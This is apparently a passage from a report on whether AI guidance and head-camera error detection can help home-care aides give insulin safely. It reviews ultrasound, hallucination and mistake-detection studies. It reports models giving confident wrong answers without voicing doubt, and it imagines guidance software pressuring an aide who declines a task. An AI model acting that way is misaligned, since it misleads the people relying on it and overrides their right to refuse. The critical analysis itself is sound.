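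A program that graded aides by how closely they matched a typical performance could therefore mark down the careful ones. An aide who stops before the injection to reread the pen's label departs from the usual sequence for a good reason. An agency could not simply pass the aides whose actions are hardest for the software to recognize, either, since a muddled performance or a dim kitchen might make recognition just as difficult. Wang and colleagues propose recognition difficulty only as one possible indicator among others. A correlation of this size has many exceptions, so relying on it to pass or fail an individual aide could produce the wrong result.

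The 16 labels also don't include the dose, which matters most when someone gives a medicine. A student who draws up 4.5 milliliters and one who draws up 9 would both be labeled "preparing medication". Similarly, with an insulin pen, an AI using such labels would recognize that the aide turned the dial but wouldn't read the number on it.

Both studies used small or specialized models, so their results are a poor guide to what the largest general models can do. *MedBench v5* (2026) tested several large general models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on clinical tasks. The leading models scored similarly on text questions, but the best model averaged only around 50 points on image tasks. These included reading printed text and following changes across a series of pictures, both of which an insulin check requires. None of the image tasks used videos of people performing procedures, though,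 and newer models may do better.

Two other projects come closer to the question. *SiMing-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can judge from continuous video if someone has performed a clinical skill correctly. The *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a similar challenge in which research teams work on a common problem. Even a model that scored well on both would need separate testing on head-camera video of aides using insulin pens in patients' kitchens before an agency knew its miss rate and false alarm rate there.

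In the meantime, this kind of software could help aides practice. If it wrongly flags a missed step during practice, the aide spends a minute checking, but the same mistake in the real evaluation could lead to someone losing their job. The software could also pick out moments in a recording for the nurse to rewatch, provided the nurse has watched the whole task first.

### Whether guidance can replace competence

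If an AI could talk aides through each step as they work and catch nearly every mistake, an agency might ask why they need to pass a test at all. The objection has some merit. Emergency dispatchers already talk untrained bystanders through chest compressions, and novices guided by AI have taken usable ultrasound images. Guidance would also help most with tasks that aides do too rarely to remember well, and for those tasks an old certificate is the weakest evidence that an aide is still competent.

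The federal regulation allows an aide who has failed a task to perform it under a registered nurse's direct supervision. A nurse in the room can physically stop the aide, but software can only give instructions, and any error it fails to catch reaches the patient unless the aide notices.

The aide's own skill would still matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a trained aide makes a serious slip in 2 of every 100 injections, an untrained aide makes one in 20 of every 100, and the system catches 90% of slips in time. With one injection a day, an uncaught slip would happen about once in 500 days with the trained aide and about once in 50 days with the untrained one. The system would have to catch 99% of the untrained aide's slips to bring that rate down to the trained aide's.

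This assumes that the guidance never stops and never causes a mistake. In a patient's home, the battery can run out or the connection can drop at any point in the visit, and what the aide needs to know depends on when that happens.

| When the guidance stops | What the aide must be able to do alone |
|---|---|
| Before fitting the needle | Put the pen down and phone the nurse instead of guessing the next step |
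| After dialing the dose | Compare the number with the written order, and turn the dial back if it is wrong |
| While pressing the plunger | Press all the way, hold for several seconds, then withdraw the needle |
| When the needle has slipped out early | Call the nurse, and not inject again to make up the loss, because nobody knows how much went in |
| After the injection, when the patient starts to sweat and tremble | Suspect low glucose, check it, give sugar if the patient can swallow safely, and get help |

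An aide has no time to phone anyone while pushing the plunger, so they must already know what to do if something goes wrong. The most dangerous problem is probably the needle slipping out, because an untrained person who sees insulin running down the patient's skin might reasonably conclude that the dose failed and give another.

A wrong instruction is harder for the aide to notice than a loss of guidance. Suppose the order is for 8 units, but the system misreads it and tells the aide to dial 18. An aide who has given this patient 8 units every morning for a month will probably question the change, and will know that the nurse must confirm a new dose first. An aide who has only ever followed the system's instructions has nothing to compare the dose with, so when the dial shows 18 and the system confirms it, everything appears to be in order. The untrained volunteers in the phone-based stroke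 experiment were likewise very confident in results that contained serious mistakes.

The aide has to know the ordered dose and where to find it in writing, tell the two pens apart, finish or abandon an injection safely, and recognize when the patient is in trouble. These are ordinary things to teach, and they don't require a nurse's judgment. Once the aide has learned them, the aide and the system can catch some of each other's errors.

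An agency that uses live guidance should check its aides with the system switched off as well as on. A nurse could have the aide use a practice pen with a pseudo-patient and turn off the guidance halfway through. On another run, the system could state the wrong dose. An aide who dials it without objecting should not pass, even if they do everything else well. The agency would also need to repeat the unguided check for aides who give insulin every day, because following prompts gives them plenty of practice at injecting but very little at remembering the next step.

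## Giving instructions while the worker acts

A competency validation shows that an aide can use an insulin pen, but the delegating nurse still has to tell the aide what a particular patient needs that morning. This duty is "right directions and communication" in the Five Rights of Delegation. The nurse gives most of the directions before the task begins, and live AI guidance would take over during the task, when the nurse is usually somewhere else.

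### What the nurse has to tell the aide

ANA and NCSBN expect each delegation to be specific to the patient, the nurse and the aide, so even a clear leaflet on insulin pens isn't enough. For the patient in the running example, the nurse might write: "Give 8 units from the pen with the orange label before breakfast. Avoid the left side of the abdomen, which has lumps from earlier injections. Send me the glucose reading by nine. If it is under 100 or over 250, or if she won't eat, don't inject, and call me." These instructions cover what to do, what to measure and when to report it.

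The nurse must also ask for regular reports on the patient's condition, and an aide who needs help or can't finish the task must tell the nurse immediately. ANA and NCSBN cite research showing that patients do better when nurses and aides communicate well.

An aide may also decline a task they are trained to do. ANA and NCSBN say that aides should accept only tasks they feel comfortable doing, given the setting and the patient's current condition. An aide who has injected the same patient for months can still refuse on a morning when the patient is unusually drowsy. If the aide tells a guidance system "I'm not happy doing this today", the system should pause the task and call the nurse. Software designed to get people through a procedure might instead treat the remark as nervousness and repeat the step in a more encouraging tone, which would pressure the aide to do a task they have a right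 to refuse.

The nurse would still provide the directions, but a guidance system could give the aide each one when it applies, which a sheet of paper on the refrigerator can't do. Ultrasound has the most thorough research on whether people perform a physical task better when software directs their hands.

### Guiding the hands of ultrasound beginners

To scan a heart, the operator presses a probe against the patient's chest and slides, tilts and turns it until a standard cross-section appears on the screen. A small movement can spoil the image, and sonographers, the technicians who perform these scans, typically train for at least two years. Guidance software analyzes the live image and shows the operator how to move the probe.

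In a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used AI guidance software to scan 30 patients each. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a review by Kumar and Blaivas (2026), reports that 98.8% of the 240 scans were good enough to assess the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, and 92.5% were good enough to assess the right ventricle. HospiMedica's *AI Guidance Helps Novices Perform Echocardiography* reports that 57.4% of the nurses' scans were adequate for judging the size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein that leads into the heart, compared with 91.5% of scans by experienced sonographers working without guidance.

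*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer program, HeartFocus, with much the same design. Eight nurses in France and the United States had half a day of training and practiced on up to nine patients, then scanned 30 patients each. An oval on the screen marked the probe's position and an arrow marked the target. When the picture was good enough, the nurse held still and the software recorded a short clip automatically. An expert also scanned every patient without guidance, and five cardiologists reviewed all the scans without knowing who had made them.

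The cardiologists could answer the four main questions, about the two ventricles and any fluid around the heart, from all 240 of the nurses' scans. The nurses recorded 2,362 of the 2,400 clips they should have (ten per patient), and about 92% of those recorded were of diagnostic quality. The quality depended heavily on how the nurse and the software made the recording.

| Type of recording | Share of the nurses' clips | Clips of diagnostic quality |
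|---|---|---|
| Automatic, once the software rated the view as good enough | 67.4% | 99.7% |
| "Best effort", the best clip so far when no view qualified for automatic recording | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| Manual, when the nurse chose the moment | 11.3% | 40.5% |

Nurses could rely on the software when it indicated success, because all but about five of the nearly 1,600 automatic recordings (99.7%) were usable. Only 40.5% of the clips that nurses recorded manually were usable, but the guidance was available for those clips too, so this figure doesn't measure how well nurses scan without help. The nurses probably recorded manually when the software couldn't find a good view, so these clips may have come from the hardest views and patients.

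The trial had no group of nurses scanning without guidance, so it can't show how much of the result came from the software. The company that makes HeartFocus paid for the trial and employed four of the researchers.

A smaller study, *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices* (Chiu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), did compare work with and without guidance. It randomly assigned 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians, none of whom had used ultrasound before, to one of the two conditions. Each participant scanned ten healthy volunteers, with three minutes per volunteer to find the space between the liver and the right kidney, where blood can collect after an injury. The guidance software rated the image during the scan and displayed a prompt to hold the probe still once it was in the right position.

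Experts considered 84% of the guided clips acceptable for clinical use, compared with 68% of the unguided ones. Guidance added about 14 seconds per scan, mostly in the first few attempts. Guidance helped, but much less than the 84% alone would suggest, because beginners already succeeded about two times in three without it. Healthy volunteers in a laboratory are also easier to scan than injured patients.

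Guidance does not help every beginner. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to find one standard view of the heart in three volunteers, both with and without guidance. Ten were emergency medicine residents in their second or third year, and guidance raised their share of scans in the correct plane from 37% to 60%. The other 14 were novices, mostly first-year residents. Their share was 17% without guidance and 26% with it, a difference that could easily be chance, and their median time rose from 75 to 136 seconds with guidance.

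The researchers suspect that the novices couldn't yet control the probe well enough to benefit from the directions. They had 20 minutes of teaching, far less than the nurses who used HeartFocus, which may explain much of the difference. The study included only 14 novices, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, it supports teaching the physical skill first. An aide may understand the instruction "keep the needle still while you press the plunger" but be unable to do it with one hand.

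People can also learn from guidance. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at Stanford in which 38 residents carried a portable ultrasound device on the wards for two weeks. Half of the devices had guidance. The researchers then tested the residents on a different device without guidance. Those who had practiced with guidance took better images and found five views of the heart in a median of 151 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for the others. They had each used the devices only about five times.

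This shows that prompts don't necessarily prevent learning, which is encouraging for aides who would follow them every day. But the residents could see the picture change as they moved the probe, so they were learning what each movement did. An aide who follows the prompt "dial 8 units" learns very little about why the dose is 8.

*Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Huh and Park, 2026) reviews 31 studies on ultrasound guidance and training and concludes that the evidence is strongest for a few standard views of the heart. Most of the studies measured whether experts found the images adequate, and few measured patient outcomes. The review also recommends that researchers report how often an expert had to rescue a scan. A trial of insulin guidance would need to report equivalent figures, such as the number of wrong doses, episodes of low glucose and calls to the nurse.

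### Why an injection is harder to direct

In ultrasound, the software guides the worker using the same image the worker is trying to produce. It receives this image directly from the probe, and if the right structures appear, the attempt has worked. When an aide gives an injection, a camera on the aide's head shows hands, an injection pen and part of a kitchen table, and the system has to infer from these whether the patient is getting the right dose.

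When an ultrasound view is poor, the operator moves the probe and tries again, which takes extra time but doesn't harm the patient. Mistakes in an insulin injection can be corrected just as safely during the first few steps, but not during the last ones.

| Step | What shows that it worked | Whether the aide can repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the pen | The name on the label | Yes |
| Priming | A drop at the tip of the needle | Yes, at the cost of a little insulin |
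| Dialing the dose | The number in the window, if no thumb covers it | Yes, the dial turns back |
| Choosing the site | The position on the body, although the aide has to feel for lumps | Yes, until the needle goes in |
| Pressing the plunger | The dial returns to zero, even if some of the insulin ran down the skin | No |
| Holding the needle in place | The seconds that pass before the aide withdraws it | No |

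The case for machine direction is therefore much stronger before the needle goes in. The system can prompt the aide to turn the pen towards the light, move a thumb or prime the pen again, and repeating a prompt does no harm. During the injection, it can do little more than count the seconds aloud.

The HeartFocus results suggest how to design the earlier part. The system should confirm the dose only when it can clearly read the window. If it can't, the aide should stop, because the cases the software can't read are likely to include the ones where something is wrong. But an aide in a badly lit bedroom may get no confirmation for weeks and learn to go ahead without it. The agency would then have to fix the lighting or stop using the system there.

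In the ultrasound studies, an expert also read the result. HeartFocus helped the nurses obtain the pictures, but a cardiologist remained responsible for interpreting them and could ask for another if one was poor. Normally, nobody checks the dose an aide has dialed before the aide injects it. An agency could add this check by having the system send a nurse a picture of the pen's label and dose window for approval before each injection. The nurse would need only a few seconds per patient, but would have to be available every morning when the aides were ready, which removes part of the reason for using an AI.

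The instructions also differ in content. HeartFocus guides its users to the same ten views in every patient, so its makers can check those targets once. Insulin directions change with the patient and, on a sliding scale, with the morning's glucose reading. If somebody enters 18 units in the plan instead of 8, the system will guide the aide to 18, and nothing in the picture will look wrong.

Kumar and Blaivas warn that an ultrasound tool that performs well in one setting can fail in another, sometimes dangerously. Models trained on images from one manufacturer's machines often lose accuracy on another's. Insulin pens also differ in window size, number color and how the dial moves, so a model that performs well with one pen may not perform as well with another.

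By these standards, some other nursing tasks, such as photographing a healing wound, would suit machine direction better than injecting insulin does. The software can check that the picture is sharp, shows the whole wound and includes a readable ruler. The aide can retake it as often as necessary, and the nurse then examines it for signs that the wound is getting worse. Feeding through a stomach tube is closer to the injection, since the aide can't undo the feed and a camera can't show where the end of the tube lies.

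### Instructions from general-purpose models

Ultrasound guidance software is trained for one kind of image. Most live guidance for everyday tasks uses general-purpose models, which can produce instructions for almost anything. They are therefore easier to adapt to a task like using an insulin pen, but the evidence that their instructions help beginners with physical work is weaker.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested whether AI models help novices acquire biological skills that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks such as growing cells, with no human instruction beyond safety training. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading AI models from mid-2025.

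Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference. They may have helped a little, since the AI group got further through the individual steps and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though that gap just missed statistical significance. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were often wrong about the specific materials for a more technical task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model or other resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

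The trial's task was much harder than giving an insulin injection. Participants had to work out which procedure to follow and which materials to use, while an aide has training and a short list of steps from the nurse. Participants typed their questions, and 60% uploaded pictures, but no system watched them work or interrupted when something went wrong. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how well a current model would direct an aide.

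The trial is more useful as a warning against judging such systems by written tests alone. Mid-2025 models already outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory procedure and troubleshooting, but they barely improved their users' performance in the laboratory. Similarly, a model's high score on a nursing exam would not show whether aides inject insulin more safely with its help.

A guidance system also needs a backup for when the connection drops. This could be a model small enough to run on the aide's phone. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, built a first-aid assistant small enough to run on a phone, which answers typed questions and has no camera. They further trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on about 4,400 first-aid questions and answers, then tested it on 41 new questions, such as what to do when firm pressure hasn't slowed a bleeding wound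 after ten minutes.

Four leading AI models scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant complete instructions that an untrained person could follow alone. The extra training helped, but the best version still averaged only 2.51, and none of its answers received a 5. At least one judge flagged dangerous advice in 8 of its 41 answers, and all four agreed on 4 of those. A medical professional who scored a sample of the answers gave similar marks. Having the model check its own answers for safety made almost no difference to the average score.

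Speed was another problem. On a Google Pixel 7 Pro phone, the trained model took about 7 seconds to display its first words and 15 seconds to finish an answer. An aide with a needle in the patient's skin can't wait that long. Newer small models and phones will do better on both counts, but an agency may not need a model on the phone for this task. Salvi and colleagues point out that the American Red Cross already offers an app with first-aid instructions stored on the phone. They studied a language model because it can respond to situations that stored instructions don't cover. An insulin injection can go wrong in only a few common ways, so the nurse could write instructions for these beforehand, and the phone could display them instantly.

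### When the aide asks a question

In two-way communication, the aide will ask questions. The aide can expect a nurse on the phone to answer or say, "I don't know, let me check." A language model may instead give a plausible answer without a good basis for it.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often this happens. It asks factual questions in fields including health, law and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. The company defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

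In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models varied widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Suppose two models each answer 65 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59% would give wrong answers to about 21 of the remaining 35, while one with a rate of 4% would give one or two wrong answers and mostly decline the rest. An aide would get the same number of right answers from both, but could trust an answer from the second far more.

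A model can perform well whether it guesses often or rarely. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed the most of these four, but it gave more correct answers than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon had a low guessing rate and ranked first overall when Google introduced it in October, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports. An agency should therefore ask which model a guidance product uses, and whether the maker can replace it in an update without telling anyone.

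These figures come from a test of factual recall, and a guidance system can do better by looking up the answer. Many of an aide's questions have written answers. The visit record shows which side was used yesterday, and the nurse's plan gives the number of units. If the aide asks whether a pen left out of the refrigerator all night can still be used, the system can quote the manufacturer's instructions, provided it has the right ones for that pen. In each case it should show the source, so that the aide can notice if the plan is for another patient or gives last month's dose.

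Other questions aren't answered in any document. If the aide asks, "She's only eaten half her toast. Should I still give all 8 units?", the model should send the question to the nurse with the glucose reading and a picture of the plate, but it could easily give a sensible-sounding reply about reducing the dose instead. The low-guessing models may make this mistake too. The Artificial Analysis test measures only whether a model recognizes gaps in its factual knowledge, which is different from recognizing that a question is for the nurse to decide.

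An agency could test this before any aide uses the system with a patient. A nurse would write a few hundred questions like those aides ask, some that the plan answers and some that only a nurse should settle, and count how often the system answers the questions meant for a nurse. The nurse should word the same question in several ways, since a tired aide is more likely to ask "Just give her the usual, right?" than "Should I modify the prescribed dose?"

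## Detecting mistakes while the task is under way

An aide with clear instructions can still pick up the wrong pen or dial the wrong dose without noticing. A nurse in the room would watch for such mistakes, since monitoring the task is part of supervising it. Live AI guidance can do this only if it recognizes the mistake from the video and raises an alarm in time for the aide to correct it.

### From video to alarm

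To catch mistakes during a task, a system has to recognize what the person is doing, track their progress, compare both with what should happen, and decide whether to speak.

Recognition is hard because different actions can look alike. In making tea, for example, tilting a cup to pour looks much like lifting it again afterwards, and putting a tea bag into a mug looks like steeping it (Xu, Yang and colleagues, *Pro²Assist*, 2026). Priming an insulin pen resembles injecting with it, because the aide turns the dial and presses the plunger both times. A system that mistakes priming for injecting could report an injection that hasn't happened.

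Tracking completed steps helps a system distinguish priming an injection pen from setting the dose. If it has already recorded the priming, the next turn of the dial is probably the dose. But people make mistakes and correct them, so a simple list of completed steps soon becomes inaccurate. *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps one record of what the person did and another of how far the procedure has correctly advanced. In a system built this way, if the order is for 8 units and the aide dials 18, the first record would include the wrong dose, while the second would show that the correct dose had not yet been set. When the aide turns the dial back to 8, the system can recognize a correction instead of an unexpected extra step.

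A system needs a standard to compare the video with. PROVIA uses recordings of correct performances to learn what order of steps is allowed. *ESTANet* (2026) describes a different method that runs several action detectors with different sensitivities and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error. Other systems compare the video with written instructions, which suits delegation better because the nurse has already written some. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* that a step can look right in isolation and still be a mistake at that point in the task. For example, an injection would look normal even if it were given before the glucose check.

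The system then has to decide whether its suspicion justifies an alarm. PROVIA estimates the chance of a mistake before and after observing each step, and converts both estimates into odds. It then updates a running total:

- evidence = odds of a mistake after observing the step ÷ odds before observing it
- new total = (1 + old total) × evidence

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the threshold is 50 and the system's initial estimate is that 2% of steps contain a mistake (odds of 1 to 49). A doubtful step raises the estimate to 20% (odds of 1 to 4). The evidence from that step is about 12, which brings the total to about 12, below the threshold. If the system then estimates a 10% chance that the next step is wrong, the evidence is about 5.4 and the total rises to 72, so the alarm sounds. A clearly correct step would have reduced the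 total.

Adding up evidence in this way prevents one blurred picture from setting off an alarm, but it takes time. If the two doubtful steps are dialing the dose and pressing the plunger, the total passes the threshold only after the patient has received the insulin.

General-purpose models often misjudge when to speak. *InteractionBench* (2026) tests them on requests such as "Tell me when the water boils", where they should say nothing until it does. One small model, which the researchers prompted repeatedly to decide whether to respond, scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing but only 10.9 for staying silent when it should. Across the systems tested, better timing came with more unnecessary responses. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) reports similar failures. A model that was supposed to respond once, when someone first put clay into a brick mold, responded 13 times. Another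 was 21 seconds late with its only warning that the gap to the car in front was closing rapidly.

### Working from past frames only

A live system has only the video so far, so unlike someone reviewing a finished recording, it can't see how the current action will turn out. It may also be unable to detect where the current step began or whether it has ended. Its makers have to set the alarm threshold before they know what the particular aide and kitchen look like. Many methods for detecting mistakes match the whole recording to a map of the procedure, which, as *RegulAR* (2026) notes, makes them better suited to later analysis than to live help. Zamani and Ziaeetabar call current models brittle at detecting mistakes as they happen.

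Skipped steps show most clearly why it is hard to detect mistakes during a task. An aide who hasn't primed the insulin pen may be about to do it, so an early alarm could be false. Waiting until the end of the recording would remove the doubt, but a warning would then come too late to help. In an insulin injection, the glucose reading, the priming and the dose check must all come before the needle goes in. A reasonable compromise is to treat any of these steps that hasn't been done as missed once the aide moves the pen towards the skin. That leaves only a second or two for a warning, so it would be safer to require each step to be completed before the next one begins.

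How quickly an AI must detect an error depends on the step. Li and colleagues say that detecting an error five seconds after it occurs has little practical value, but a warning that late can still prevent an injection if someone has chosen the wrong pen. Pressing the plunger may take less than five seconds, so an error at that step must be detected sooner.

### A test that a clock could pass

Wen and colleagues found a serious flaw in the usual test for live mistake detection. Two earlier systems had reported results from this test on videos of people assembling objects and putting up tents. The test cut each video at the person's first mistake, had the system divide the video into steps, and assumed the mistake was in the last one. A system could therefore succeed by always labeling the last step as wrong.

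The researchers wrote a rule that reported two events at fixed times and labelled the second a mistake, without using the video. It scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on both sets of videos, while the better of the two earlier systems had scored 0.54 and 0.47. The test also left out everything after the first mistake, although 73% of the 707 mistakes in the full set of assembly recordings came after an earlier one.

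In their own tests, Wen and colleagues used complete recordings and limited how many false alarms a system could raise per minute of correct work. They compared each system with three rules that used only the step's position or the elapsed time. The next table shows the share of mistakes that PROVIA and the best of those rules caught in videos of cooking and of mixed everyday tasks.

| False alarms allowed per minute | Cooking, PROVIA | Cooking, best rule without video | Mixed tasks, PROVIA | Mixed tasks, best rule without video |
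|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.4% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 53.2% | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| 1.0 | 83.9% | 82.6% | 21.0% | 13.9% |

At the strictest limit, PROVIA caught only about 15% of the cooking mistakes and 3% of those in mixed tasks. The best results from the other systems tested on those videos were 12.8% and 1.5%.

The 83.9% for cooking is much higher, but a rule that didn't use the video did almost as well. Nearly a third of the cooking steps contained a mistake, and people finished a step about every 43 seconds. A system that is allowed one false alarm a minute can therefore sound the alarm at most steps and catch most mistakes. Aides giving insulin should make far fewer mistakes, so most of those alarms would be false.

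If an injection takes five minutes, even 0.1 false alarms per minute means about one false alarm for every two injections. An aide who gives one injection a day would hear a false alarm about every other day. In these tests, the system caught between 3% and 15% of mistakes.

An insulin injection also has few steps, so PROVIA has little evidence to add up. On short assembly tasks with about six steps each, neither PROVIA nor any other system beat all three rules. The test contained only 17 mistakes, so the result is weak, but it gives no reason to expect better performance on short procedures.

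With false alarms limited to 0.5 per minute, PROVIA raised 82% of its correct cooking alarms before the next step. The median alarm came 9.3 seconds after the mistake ended. In the mixed tasks, where steps were much shorter, the delay was half a second. The delay occurs because the software has to wait for signs that the step has finished. A faster computer wouldn't remove it, since the software already processes 58 to 70 frames per second, faster than the video arrives.

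Chen has since applied the same kind of check to assistants that talk people through a task. An agency could ask a vendor to do something similar by running its product on recordings of injections and comparing the product's alarms with those of a timer. If the timer does about as well, the product's score is weak evidence that it can detect a mistake.

### Checking the video against written instructions

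Systems score much higher when they learn from examples of the mistakes they have to find. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) trained a vision-language model on videos of five cooking tasks, including videos with mistakes. They gave the model the written instructions, then tested it on 58 other videos of the same tasks, 25 of which contained mistakes.

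The model examines five seconds of video and checks whether the person has completed an action. If not, it adds another five seconds and checks again. Once it finds a completed action, it identifies the matching instruction, marks when the action began and ended, and labels it. The model needs the instructions because the same movement can be right or wrong depending on the step. For example, pouring water into an otherwise suitable bowl is a mistake if the recipe calls for pouring it into a different bowl that contains the oats.

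The researchers compared a single model that made all these decisions together with a chain of three models that made them one after another. The single model scored an F1 of 84.1%, and the chain scored 80.7%. Each figure is the average of separate scores for correct steps and for mistakes, so it isn't the share of mistakes caught. The single model found 28 of 33 steps that someone had done differently from the recipe, such as using sugar instead of honey. It did worse on slips, which are failed attempts that someone has to put right, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl. It found 11 of the 19 slips, and the chain found 6.

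Dialing the wrong dose on an insulin pen is closest to a slip. Here too, an error by the first model in the chain would cause errors in the later ones. If the first model misclassified dialing the dose as priming, the later models would check the dial against the two units used for priming instead of the eight units the patient needs.

The same model without the extra training scored 8.9%, even though it labeled 88.7% of the steps correctly. The 88.7% means almost nothing, because about 89% of the steps in the test were correct and a program that approved every step would have matched it. When a vendor advertises 95% accuracy, an agency needs to know what share of the test injections contained an error.

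These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than home care would be. When the single model correctly detected a mistake, its written explanation matched the reference explanation word for word 86% of the time. This suggests that many of the mistakes in the test closely resembled ones in the training videos. A home care aide may make a mistake that isn't in those videos. The researchers also tested the system on recordings, so they didn't measure whether anyone would have noticed an alarm and fixed the mistake.

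Another limitation is that the system judges only completed actions, so it can't flag a mistaken injection until the patient has already received the insulin. It could flag a wrong dose on the dial in time, but only if it finished judging that action before the aide injected. Processing and labeling an action took 5.6 seconds on average, plus the wait for the next five-second check. The researchers hadn't tried to make it faster.

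### Detecting the wrong drug

The strongest result from health care comes from a narrower task, detecting when someone draws medicine from the wrong vial. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere built a system that does this with a head-mounted camera, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024. *A new set of eyes*, the researchers' own account, reports that they recorded 13 anesthesiology providers in 17 operating rooms at two hospitals over 55 days.

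In a test on 418 syringe draws, the system detected 99.6% of vial swaps (its sensitivity) and accepted 98.8% of correct draws (its specificity).

In many of the videos, hands hid part of the label, and other vials and syringes lay in the background. University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* explains that the system identified drugs from the size and shape of the vial and syringe, the color of the vial's cap and the size of the print, without reading the words on the vials. It classified labels about as well on recordings from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

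Checking by camera could be valuable because it doesn't depend on a busy person remembering an extra step, and people often skip the existing checks. In a survey of 109 anesthesiology providers, the median provider scanned or manually recorded the drug label only 20% of the time.

The team staged the errors in a simulated operating room because making deliberate mistakes with patients would be unethical, co-lead author Kelly Michaelsen explained in an NBC News story carried by NBC DFW. Patient Safety Learning's *Detecting clinical medication errors with AI enabled wearable cameras* (2024) likewise describes the 418 draws as a mixture of routine care and a controlled environment. Staging the errors was the right decision, but the result may not apply to mistakes that tired people make by accident.

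The false alarm rate can also rise when a system moves from a laboratory to a real room. *Exploring AI-assisted cameras to assess use of contact precautions* describes a camera system that detected when staff entered a zone around a patient's bed. Its specificity was 95% in a simulation laboratory but 84% in an intensive care room with real patients, so the false alarm rate roughly tripled, from 5% to 16%. The system still detected 98% of entries in the intensive care room.

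The Washington system compares a vial with a syringe, both of which are in view. But if an aide picks up the fast-acting pen instead of the long-acting one, the pen's label is still correct, so a system also needs the nurse's plan and the time of day to detect the mistake. The study also didn't test whether the system could detect a wrong dose. GeekWire reported that detecting the wrong volume of medicine was one of the team's next steps.

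A related device has already given live alerts. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 145-gram camera that costs about $100 and sounds a buzzer when it detects a mismatch. It needs no internet connection, which would be useful in many homes. Clinicians who tried it in eight surgical sessions at a hospital in Uganda found it comfortable and reported no disruption. But the researchers did not measure how many errors it missed or how often it gave false alarms.

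### Why clever models misread simple pictures

The general-purpose models behind most live guidance are now very good at difficult reasoning, but they still make mistakes with ordinary pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%).

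The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and ran each question repeatedly. Astra's chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was 92.4%. An aide who gives injections every morning needs this kind of consistency. The researchers had chosen questions that some earlier models got wrong, so these figures don't predict how often a model would misread an insulin pen.

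Some of the errors are still relevant to reading the dose window. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. On many pens, the dial shows odd doses only as lines between the printed even numbers, so an error of one position is easy to make and hard to notice. Partly hidden objects contributed to 16% of the failures, and a thumb over the window would create the same difficulty.

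Giving the model more time to reason helps little with vision tasks. Using high instead of low reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability by only 3 percentage points on these tasks, compared with 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Extra reasoning can't recover a digit that the model misread, and it delays the alarm.

Adding a second model to check the first may not help much, because different models tended to fail on the same question. In one set of four similar spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Two models reading the same badly lit dial could therefore give the same wrong number. A second picture from a different angle would be a more independent check.

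The aide also can't rely on the model to express doubt when it is wrong. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 7% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge identified the expressions of doubt, as well as the causes of the errors. A second AI judge attributed nearly the same share of errors to vision as the first.

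*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, attributes 53% of failures to perception and 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show. Both kinds of failure would matter if an AI were supervising an injection.

### Which insulin errors a camera can catch

A camera has a good chance of seeing some common errors with insulin pens, because they happen at the tip of the pen. *Ketosis Home Management in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes in Germany* reports three such errors among adolescents with diabetes and their caregivers who demonstrated an injection. More than 90% skipped the pen's safety test or did it incorrectly, about a third left the needle cap on, and 27% of the adolescents and 14% of the caregivers failed to attach the needle. Trained aides would probably do better, since none of the participants were trained aides and some normally used a pump.

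| Error | Should a camera catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
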